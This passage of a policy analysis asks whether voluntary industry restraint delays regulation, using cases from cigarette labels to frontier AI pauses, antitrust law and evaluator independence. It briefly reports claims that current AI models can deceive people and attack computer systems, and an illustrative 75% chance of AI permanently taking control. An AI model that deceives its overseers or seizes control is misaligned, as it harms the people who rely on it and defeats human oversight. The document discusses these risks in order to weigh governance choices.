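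Releases reached the 50% goal a year early, but the programme did not cause the whole reduction. Reductions were counted from three years before the programme began, so some had already happened by then. Governments were also phasing out two of the 17 chemicals under an international treaty because they damage the ozone layer.

In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (2008), Innes and Sam compared companies that joined a voluntary pollution-reduction program with companies that didn't. Members cut their pollution more, and the EPA and state agencies inspected them less often afterwards. Companies also seem to have joined partly because they expected fewer inspections. This fits Egorov and Harstad's model, in which the regulator prefers to wait.

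Companies chose whether to join, so those that did may have differed from those that didn't in ways that also affected inspections. A company with competent environmental managers might be both more likely to volunteer and less likely to attract complaints. Innes and Sam used statistical methods to allow for such differences, but these methods can't rule out their influence the way random assignment would. It also isn't clear that the public lost anything, because if members were polluting less, inspectors were right to spend their time elsewhere.

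Voluntary restraint can also backfire with regulators. Dana and Nadler cite work by Lyon and Maxwell suggesting that agencies may demand more from companies that have shown they can do better. For example, an agency that sees a factory halve its emissions may set stricter limits for that factory later.

Fewer inspections did not exempt 33/50 members from any existing rules. Congress had also greatly expanded the law in 1990 by amending the Clean Air Act to make the EPA set standards for 189 toxic air pollutants, including most of the chemicals on the 33/50 list. The volunteers may have gained some relief from inspections while the EPA prepared those standards, but by 1991 it was too late for them to stop Congress from requiring the standards.

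## When restraint has delayed regulation and when it has not

Voluntary restraint probably held off a rule in only two of fourteen cases, which range from cigarette labels to frontier AI. The two are the cigarette makers' 1970 agreement to publish tar and nicotine levels and the video game ratings of 1994. In four others, restraint may well have helped, but nobody can separate its effect from that of lobbying or sympathetic politicians.

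The years in the table run from the start of the restraint to the first binding national rule on the same conduct, so they include delay from every cause. The last column is a judgement about whether restraint made the rule later or weaker. "High" means it probably did, "medium" means it plausibly contributed, and "low" means other causes are enough to explain the outcome.

| Case | What was held back | Who joined | Threatened rule | Years to a binding rule | Strongest rival explanation | Confidence |
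|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British cigarette labels, 1972 | Almost nothing | The industry as a whole | Compulsory health warnings | 19 | Ministers preferred partnership | Medium |
| US cigarette advertising code, 1964 | Advertising that appealed to the young, on paper | Nine firms, almost the whole market | FTC warnings in advertisements | 8 | Lobbying and tobacco-state politicians | Medium |
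| Tar and nicotine levels, 1970 | Advertisements without the figures | The cigarette makers | FTC disclosure rule | No rule followed | The FTC might have lost in court | High |
| Juul, 2018 | Flavoured pods | The market leader | FDA action against flavours | About 1, for a partial rule | Campaigning by vape shops | Low |
| Liquor, 1936 | Broadcast advertising | About 90% of distillers | Ban on broadcast alcohol advertising | None in 90 | Broadcasters' code; later, the First Amendment | Medium, for 1952 |
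| Video games, 1994 | Unrated games | Nearly all publishers | Federal ratings commission | None in 32 | The First Amendment | High |
| New medicines, 2005 | Early consumer advertising | Nearly all large drug companies | Moratorium of two or three years | None in 21 | The First Amendment and lobbying | Low |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two types of experiment | Apparently every laboratory | None at first; a federal statute by 1977 | No statute in 52; funding rules after 2 | Evidence that the risks were small | Low |
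| Online ad profiles, 2000 | Names attached to browsing records | DoubleClick | General privacy law | None in 26 | A new FTC chairman; disputes over state laws | Low |
| Police face recognition, 2020 | Sales to police | Three firms with few police customers | Limits in a policing bill | None in 6 | A dispute over suing officers | Low |
| Instagram, 2021 | A children's app; later, some features for teenagers | One company | Kids Online Safety Act | None in 5 | Objections in the House | Low |
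| Frontier AI, 2023 | Some releases and one training run | Leading developers, to differing degrees | Federal safety law | Under 1, for an order since revoked; no statute in 3 | The president's opposition and lobbying | Low |
| Drug prices, 1993 | Price rises | 21 companies | Price controls | 29 | The collapse of Clinton's whole reform | Low |
| Hospital costs, 1977 | Growth in costs | The main hospital and doctors' bodies | Cap on hospital revenue | 5 | Lobbying; Carter's weakness in Congress | Medium |

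### Testing the conditions

Fourteen hand-picked cases can't support a statistical test, but they can show whether a supposed condition for success has obvious exceptions.

Almost by definition, restraint can delay regulation only when there is a credible threat of it, but that threat is far from sufficient. Video game publishers and Juul both faced one, yet Juul's product withdrawals gained it little time.

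A threat seems to produce a lasting bargain more often when the person making it says what would satisfy them. Senator Lieberman said he would rather the games industry rated its own products, and the FTC suspended its tar rule in return for disclosure. Senator Frist also made a specific demand, a two-year wait before advertising new medicines, but the drug companies' trade body did not meet it.

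Of the conditions, near-complete participation has the best record. In all six cases rated medium or high, nearly the whole industry had signed up, at least through its trade bodies. This agrees with the survey experiments, in which programmes that every company joined reduced support for a law the most. The new-drug pledges, which nearly every large company joined, are an exception, perhaps because they promised so little.

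The cost of restraint better explains which industries try it than whether it works. Cusumano and colleagues argue that companies restrain themselves when the threat of regulation is credible and the cost is manageable, and prefer to lobby or sue when the cost is very high. Game ratings fit this pattern well. Microsoft's refusal to sell face recognition to the police cost even less, because it had no police customers for it, but the refusal did not visibly slow any law.

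Visible, checkable limits can help or hurt an industry's efforts to delay regulation. Whether the hospitals' numerical target helped their allies or their critics depended on whether the hospitals met it. American alcohol companies have a code that commits them to avoid advertising in media where more than 28.4% of the audience is underage. *Harmful Marketing* reports that no independent body monitors or enforces the code and that companies often disregard it. Even so, Congress has not replaced it with a law.

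The absence of a new scandal also helps restraint delay regulation, though not always. The tar agreement survived partly because no dramatic event discredited it, whereas senators introduced their children's safety bill five months after Frances Haugen's disclosures about Instagram. But no federal law on games followed the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, even though President Clinton ordered an FTC inquiry that found children could easily buy violent games.

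Having only one legislature to satisfy helps an industry if the legislature's leaders are already inclined to wait, but not otherwise. British cigarette makers did well before a single legislature for 19 years, while Australia's Parliament quickly passed an age limit for social media despite Instagram's Teen Accounts. The American cases suggest that a close vote in a small committee is more useful, because an industry then has to win over only one or two people with its restraint. A single vote in committee decided both the liquor bill of 1952 and the hospital bill of 1978.

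Penalties for defectors are harder to assess, because an industry can adopt them and never use them. The cigarette makers did this with their 1964 code. Hollywood took its penalties more seriously. Cusumano and colleagues report that its code office threatened studios with fines of $25,000, and that the number of films needing cuts or bans in New York fell by 70% between 1934 and 1940. The distillers stayed off the air for decades without fining anyone, though broadcasters would have refused most of their commercials anyway.

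### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself without penalties. Its trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at one company could hurt even careful companies.

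Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes listed what companies should work on but set no required results. For example, one practice was "ongoing reduction of wastes", with no amount specified, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. Members graded themselves each year. One of the association's board members called the programme's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but in its first decade it never did.

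*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. King and Lenox used the emissions that factories reported to the government from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then estimated what a factory of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each factory by how far it was above or below that level.

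About 130 of the companies belonged in 1990, and 160 by 1996. Members tended to be larger, more focused on chemicals and better known. King and Lenox measured how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name. Members also polluted more than similar companies. This makes sense if membership works as a kind of insurance, since a company with a poor record has more to gain from sharing its competitors' good reputation.

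After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members when each was compared with similar factories. The gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in companies' annual improvement. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it had little power to detect an effect. The study therefore provides no evidence that membership helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

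The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. At company level, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards non-members. They also acknowledge the less damning possibility that members reported their early emissions more fully and so looked dirtier than they were.

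Responsible Care did not hold off legislation either. In 1986, before the American programme existed, Congress required companies to report their toxic emissions, and it greatly strengthened the Clean Air Act 13 months after the programme began.

The association later tightened the scheme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry representative saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes, alongside a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits the research with a direct role in the reform. The security programme may have bought the industry some time. A Senate committee approved a bill on chemical plant security in July 2002, but Congress did not give the government general powers over plant security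 until 2006. The industry also lobbied against the bill.

The nuclear power industry shows how outside penalties can strengthen self-regulation. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American power companies set up their own safety institute. The institute twice gave its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which shut down a plant in one of those cases. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". Nuclear companies were also fewer and competed less, so the threat of a shutdown may not be the only reason their scheme worked better.

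### Firms that do not join

A company can gain a good deal from its trade association without joining. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, points out that non-members still benefit from the association's lobbying. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so non-members also share the damage from other companies' failures.

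Companies that don't join a voluntary restraint can affect how long it delays regulation. They can sell what other companies have given up, as makers of disposable e-cigarettes did after Juul withdrew its flavours. They also give regulators a reason to act, as the FTC argued when it asked for a law on online profiling. And they can lead companies that do restrain themselves to support regulation. Meta's 2026 settlement, for example, pays American states more if those states impose similar limits on its rivals.

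Large customers can enforce voluntary rules without a law. Maurer's *The New Self-Governance* examines six private schemes, covering coffee, dolphin-safe tuna, fisheries, lumber, food processing and artificial DNA. He attributes their strength to the power of large retailers and manufacturers over their suppliers. A supplier that ignores the rules loses the customer, whether or not it belongs to an association. Console makers and large shops had the same power over video game publishers, but no company had it over the firms selling face recognition to police, which could deal with each department directly.

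### Delaying a law and protecting the public

Sharma, Teret and Brownell (2010), in *The food industry and self-regulation*, also cite forestry and fishing as successes, and contrast them with tobacco, where they call self-regulation "an abject failure". They asked whether the public should trust food companies' promises about labels, school sales and marketing to children, and proposed eight standards for judging those promises. The standards include basing codes on science, setting benchmarks in advance, reporting publicly on compliance and having groups that the industry doesn't fund evaluate the results. Responsible Care in its first decade would have failed on benchmarks and outside evaluation. The video game ratings did better, because the FTC sent children into shops to test them.

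Success, as they define it, is almost unrelated to whether restraint delays regulation. Three of the six cases rated medium or high in the table come from tobacco, the industry they consider the worst failure. Forestry certification, by contrast, developed after governments failed to agree on a treaty in 1992, so it had no imminent law to delay. A code that protects nobody can still give a reluctant politician a reason to wait, so lawmakers need standards like these before they accept a voluntary code instead of a law.

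PepsiCo responded in *The role and challenges of the food industry in addressing chronic disease* that several of the suggestions had merit. But in *Thinking Forward*, Brownell (2012), who had helped write the standards, called the belief that collaboration was the only solution "a trap" and urged governments to regulate.

### What ends a delay

Regulation can remain delayed even after one company ends an industry's voluntary restraint, because a law still needs enough votes to pass. Seagram's return to television advertising ended the distillers' abstention, but Congress still did not ban liquor ads.

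New harm is more dangerous to an industry because it both makes people angry enough to organise and discredits the industry's promises of restraint. The vaping injuries of 2019 briefly led the Trump administration to plan a much wider flavour ban. Business partners may react faster than lawmakers. Cusumano and colleagues report that the video site Pornhub increased moderation after Congress exposed websites to more lawsuits in 2018. In December 2020, a New York Times investigation found videos of child abuse on the site. Four senators introduced a bill the next day, but Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments, and within about a week the site had removed almost 9 million of its 13.5 million videos.

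Courts can shorten a delay in regulation or remove an industry's reason for restraint. One court moved up the deadline for e-cigarette makers to apply to the FDA. The Supreme Court struck down New York's film censorship law in 1965, and three years later the Hollywood studios replaced their code with age ratings, which restricted films much less.

A European directive ended the longest measured delay for cigarette labels by forcing Britain to require health warnings. International treaties can have a similar effect. *Legal and regulatory instruments for NCD prevention*, a review of laws against chronic disease, suggests that food and alcohol remain largely self-regulated partly because they lack a treaty like the one on tobacco. It also reports a rival view, that these industries learned from the tobacco industry's mistakes and presented themselves as part of the solution.

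A voluntary code can influence what a law says even when it doesn't prevent the law. In Brazil, self-regulatory codes helped the alcohol industry win exemptions for many beers and wines from the legal limits on advertising, according to *As Long as It Comes off as a Cigarette Ad*, an article on gender and the marketing of tobacco and alcohol.

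## Should frontier AI developers use restraint as a strategy?

In most of the historical cases, other causes are enough to explain why a law came late or not at all, so restraint looks like an unreliable way to avoid regulation. Frontier AI developers could still have other reasons to hold back. People who recommend restraint have at least three different aims, and an argument for one can count against another.

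Developers could use voluntary restraint to avoid legislation, doing just enough that Congress sees no need to act. No frontier developer publicly defends this strategy. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements in September. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the government to have the power to stop dangerous releases. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the companies' voluntary commitments as a path towards self-regulation, but supporting self-regulation does not have to mean wanting to use it to block a law.

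Developers could also hold back to give lawmakers time to write good laws. Amodei openly defends this strategy and presented Anthropic's November measures as first steps towards legislation.

Finally, developers could hold back for the sake of safety, whatever lawmakers do. Sam Altman has said AI progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" because safety checks are worth the delay. Amodei shares this aim and says Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

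If Congress does nothing, a developer that used restraint to avoid legislation has achieved its aim, but one that used it to buy time for a good law has not. A developer that held back for safety may have achieved its aim whether or not Congress acts.

### The case for holding back

Companies can act much faster than legislatures. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares politicians to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and the evaluators had started by the end of November. Illinois won't require independent audits of frontier developers until 2028. Comparing the two is slightly unfair to Illinois, because Anthropic had to bind only itself.

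Restraint can also give lawmakers tested policies to copy. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop the idea of scaling policies like Anthropic's, made this argument in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought that adopting good policies could greatly reduce risk and would make effective regulation more likely. He wrote that he would have had serious reservations if he had expected them to make regulation harder. He also thought that a lasting, enforced, worldwide pause would reduce risk further but would be costly and politically difficult.

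Three years later, Christiano's view of regulation looks about half right. Three states have passed laws that resemble the companies' policies, but Congress has not. He also expected the policies to make a pause more likely if safeguards weren't ready in time. That has looked doubtful since February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

Another argument for restraint is that it might help avert a badly designed political response to a crisis. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, expect the public to demand action if AI that automates AI research turns out to be seriously dangerous. They fear "ill-thought-out or even draconian policies", and cite a recent proposal to ban AI data centres. Such a ban would slow AI research, but it would also keep new computing power from the rest of the economy. They want the government to decide in advance which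 kinds of research are dangerous and at what point limits should begin. Restraint by developers might make an accident less likely and test a milder alternative to draconian policies.

Australia's Parliament passed an age limit for social media in eight days, and most children got around it, which fits the worry about hasty laws. But lawmakers often act only after something has gone wrong, so a company that prevents an accident may also prevent a good law. This matters if the main purpose of restraint is to lead to regulation, but if the purpose is safety, preventing the accident is enough.

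Amodei's main argument for restraint is that alignment research needs more time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody knew how to use the extra months. The models were too weak to deceive people or attack computer systems, so studying those dangers in them was like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models do these things, and researchers can learn from them. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

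The biologists of 1974 learned little about the dangers of recombinant DNA during their pause because they had stopped the experiments that would have tested for them. Amodei's plan avoids this problem, since a developer that delays its next model can keep studying its current ones. But the plan still depends on those findings applying to stronger models, which may misbehave in ways that weaker ones can't.

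### Does restraint take the pressure off lawmakers?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission and a persistent critic of the White House Accord, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that it leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, he makes the general point that "power does not regulate itself." The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) also concludes that the Accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Survey experiments give some support to the fear that promises will replace law. In these experiments, demand for strict regulation fell most when a whole industry joined a shallow programme.

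Defenders can answer that Congress was far from agreement before the Accord existed, and that voluntary promises did not visibly slow the states. They can also treat an industry's offer as a starting point. For example, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the plan for common standards that AI executives proposed to G7 leaders, but adding governments and civil society to the process and making the results enforceable. The Accord could develop in the same way, though nothing in it requires this.

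Even a short delay in legislation could cancel out the time that some of these measures gain. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days. If the announcement also led Congress to pass a law a week later than it otherwise would have, the public would be exposed to those capabilities without a law for four or five more days. The 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei wants for every developer could still gain time if legislation were delayed longer, because it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months.

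This calculation leaves out anything Anthropic achieves in the six weeks. If its staff make the next model safer, the delay may be worthwhile even though Congress acts a little later. The calculation counts most heavily against restraint meant only to give lawmakers time.

### Promises that companies can withdraw

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Anthropic's record offers some support for this expectation.

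On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers also cited Anthropic's promise to pause, which it had dropped in February. In its newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026), the Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Because the signers' views of AI differ so much, they probably agree more about Anthropic's inconsistency than about what it should do instead.

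Twelve days later, Amodei answered the charge of racing in the essay that announced the training delay, though he did not present the delay as a response to the statement. He wrote that Anthropic wants a "Race to the Top", in which it shows that careful practices are possible and competition pushes other companies to adopt them. Amodei asks recruits who join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The argument therefore gives Anthropic a reason to stay ahead even while it calls for everyone to slow down.

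Governments withdraw rules too, as President Trump did with Biden's executive order on AI. Repealing a statute is much harder, because it takes a new vote in both chambers of Congress, while a company can rewrite its policy if its own leaders agree. A published promise does at least leave a record, which is why the Center for AI Safety could hold Anthropic to its earlier words.

### Rivals at home and in China

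If one developer stops, others can build the same thing. Anthropic's research institute wrote that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Each developer may think it is more careful than its competitors and should therefore keep going. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has resisted a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News, and *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that China is not expected to join a voluntary one.

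Lifland and colleagues reply that a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, and could also steal American algorithms. If American models improved more slowly, there would be less to copy. This is plausible, but an American slowdown would have less effect on China if Chinese developers came to rely more on their own research.

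### How much time is enough?

Lifland supports many of Amodei's proposals but thinks they fall far short. His group, the AI Futures Project, believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.

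Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that AI's benefits are too great to give up. His plan includes talks with China, but as its last and hardest step.

Lifland and colleagues use an illustration to explain why they want more than action by one country. They suppose that AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating coding to beating top human experts at nearly everything, and that going at full speed would bring a 75% chance of AI permanently taking control from people. Strict American rules might cut the chance to 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. They stress that they are highly uncertain about the numbers, but if the numbers are even roughly plausible, the remaining 40% risk is a reason to seek a treaty.

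The disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is. If a year or two of extra work is enough, American developers might gain that time by slowing together. If alignment takes many years, American companies can't gain enough time through restraint, which would mainly serve as practice for an international deal. Lifland gives this as one reason to welcome Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. Diplomacy has also progressed a little, with the White House taking steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

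### Who gains from a slowdown?

David Sacks accuses the companies of regulatory capture and of wanting to use safety rules to protect their position. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) takes its title from his jibe about the state offices that license American drivers, which are known for long queues. According to Olson, Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have both pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* adds that a ten-person start-up cannot staff a compliance department as Anthropic can.

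Anthropic replied, in a post on X archived by the newsletter The Code, that it tries to design proposals that slow the leaders and help smaller rivals. California's SB 53, for example, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The company also says it would prefer pacing that restricts only the very best models, leaving others free to catch up.

Both sides could be right about different rules, because slowing every developer equally protects the leader, while a ceiling on capability helps its competitors. Suppose the leading developer scores 100 on some measure of capability, its rival scores 90, and each gains 10 points a month. The rival is then one month behind. If a rule halves everyone's pace, the rival needs two months to close the same 10-point gap. If a rule instead holds all models at 110 for six months, the leader reaches the ceiling after one month and the rival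 draws level a month later. Amodei's waiting period is closer to a ceiling, because it restricts the use of models that advance the frontier.

A rule can benefit Anthropic without harming anyone else. The investor Gavin Baker, whom Olson quotes, thought Amodei was surely sincere and that his proposals would also be good for Anthropic's business. The useful test of a rule is whether it would be worth having if a competitor had proposed it.

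### Who checks the companies?

Olson thinks distrust is the main obstacle to quick action. The evidence is statements from officials, investors and executives, not a poll, so it shows more about opinion in Washington and Silicon Valley than among the public. Sceptics also distrust the evaluators, pointing to financial and personal ties between Anthropic and METR.

Karpf explains how such ties could weaken a check even if everyone meant well. An evaluator with a desk at Anthropic would do much the same work as its employees, probably for much less money, and might eventually apply for a job there. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. He thinks a closer parallel is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

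Amodei has since proposed making embedded evaluators compulsory, which partly addresses this. Until a law passes, evaluators depend on the company's permission. They can expose a broken promise, which the public couldn't count on before, but they can't force the company to keep its promises.

### What antitrust law allows

Developers that want to slow down together face a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, meaning no justification counts. Agreements to restrict output are a classic example, and Felstead warns that a court could see a joint pause as such an agreement.

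The risk depends on how the pause works. Alaga and Schuett, two AI governance researchers, propose a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it. Other developers hear of the failure and pause similar models, and everyone resumes once the model meets agreed safety standards. Felstead compares several versions.

| How developers commit to pausing | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
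|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs its own contract with a shared auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | In between, because one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| All sign a formal agreement to pause | High, because a court might call it illegal per se |

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an agreement between competitors. Safety may not be a valid defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

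On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they allege an illegal agreement to improve competing products more slowly, and want an injunction and three times their losses. Their case rests almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat these statements as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead, but they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

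The suit may well fail, because talking about safety is not the same as agreeing to slow down. But it could still discourage companies from making public, specific commitments that outsiders can check.

Amodei says government support is needed, and has suggested that officials mediate and that developers get a narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, and that the administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep rivals out. Yet Sacks had dared two of the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, which they remain free to do separately. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also oppose an exemption and call the request "a ruse".

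According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrower bill in July, with an exemption for developers that share information about threats. The exemption would help developers warn one another about an attack, but apparently not agree on a slower pace.

Antitrust specialists mostly prefer official guidance to an antitrust exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel it had chosen. Almost nobody wanted Congress to write a special exemption, and the most common answer was that existing law was adequate but guidance would help. Several members suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that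 developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But a favorable letter would not stop consumers or state attorneys general from suing, and in 1993 the department turned down the drug companies' request for something similar.

Felstead explains that a statute requiring every frontier developer to stop at specified danger levels would avoid most of these difficulties, as the broadcast advertising ban did for cigarette makers. Antitrust law therefore gives a developer that wants a coordinated slowdown a reason to seek legislation sooner.

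### Designing restraint that does not replace law

A developer that wants regulation can design its restraint to be harder for politicians to use as an excuse to wait. Frontier developers have tried some of the obvious ways to do this.

| Design choice | Have frontier AI developers tried it? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| An expiry date aimed at lawmakers | Apparently not | Congress missed Amazon's deadline on face recognition, and Amazon extended its halt |
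| Outside verification | Yes, at Anthropic; OpenAI has promised it | Too early to judge; no federal law protects the evaluators' access |
| Public support for a named bill | In part | Anthropic backed California's SB 53, which became law |
| Triggers that do not depend on rivals | Yes | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, but has since adopted a 14-day wait |

The 2023 White House commitments were meant to last until regulation arrived, which gave lawmakers no deadline. An expiry date would create one, but a company can hardly threaten to drop a safeguard that it says people need. It could instead set a date for withdrawing its endorsement of the voluntary scheme. For example, a signatory of the Accord could announce that if Congress has not made the terms binding by the end of 2027, it will keep its safeguards but publicly call the scheme a failure. Politicians would then find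 it harder to cite the company's participation as a reason to delay regulation.

Verification is easier when evaluators check quantities rather than intentions. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring developers to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Because safety research is hard to distinguish from other AI research, developers would have to publish nearly all the results and code from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its own models would then be funding research that its competitors could also use. The group proposes this as regulation, but one developer could try a smaller version and let evaluators report on it.

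Anthropic's support for specific bills has been uneven. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* reports that Anthropic first opposed California's SB 1047, then told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. Its support for the milder SB 53 was clearer. Amodei's plan for federal legislation is an early outline, so nobody can yet tell how much he would accept in a bill written by others.

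Triggers are the hardest part to design. A promise to stop only if competitors also stop may never take effect, because each developer can wait for the others. A promise to stop regardless of what competitors do requires a large sacrifice, and Anthropic abandoned its own after about two and a half years. The 14-day wait may last longer because each use of it requires a much smaller sacrifice. A developer could also promise several months' public notice before loosening any trigger. California's law does not require such notice, which would give lawmakers time to make the original promise legally binding before the change took effect.
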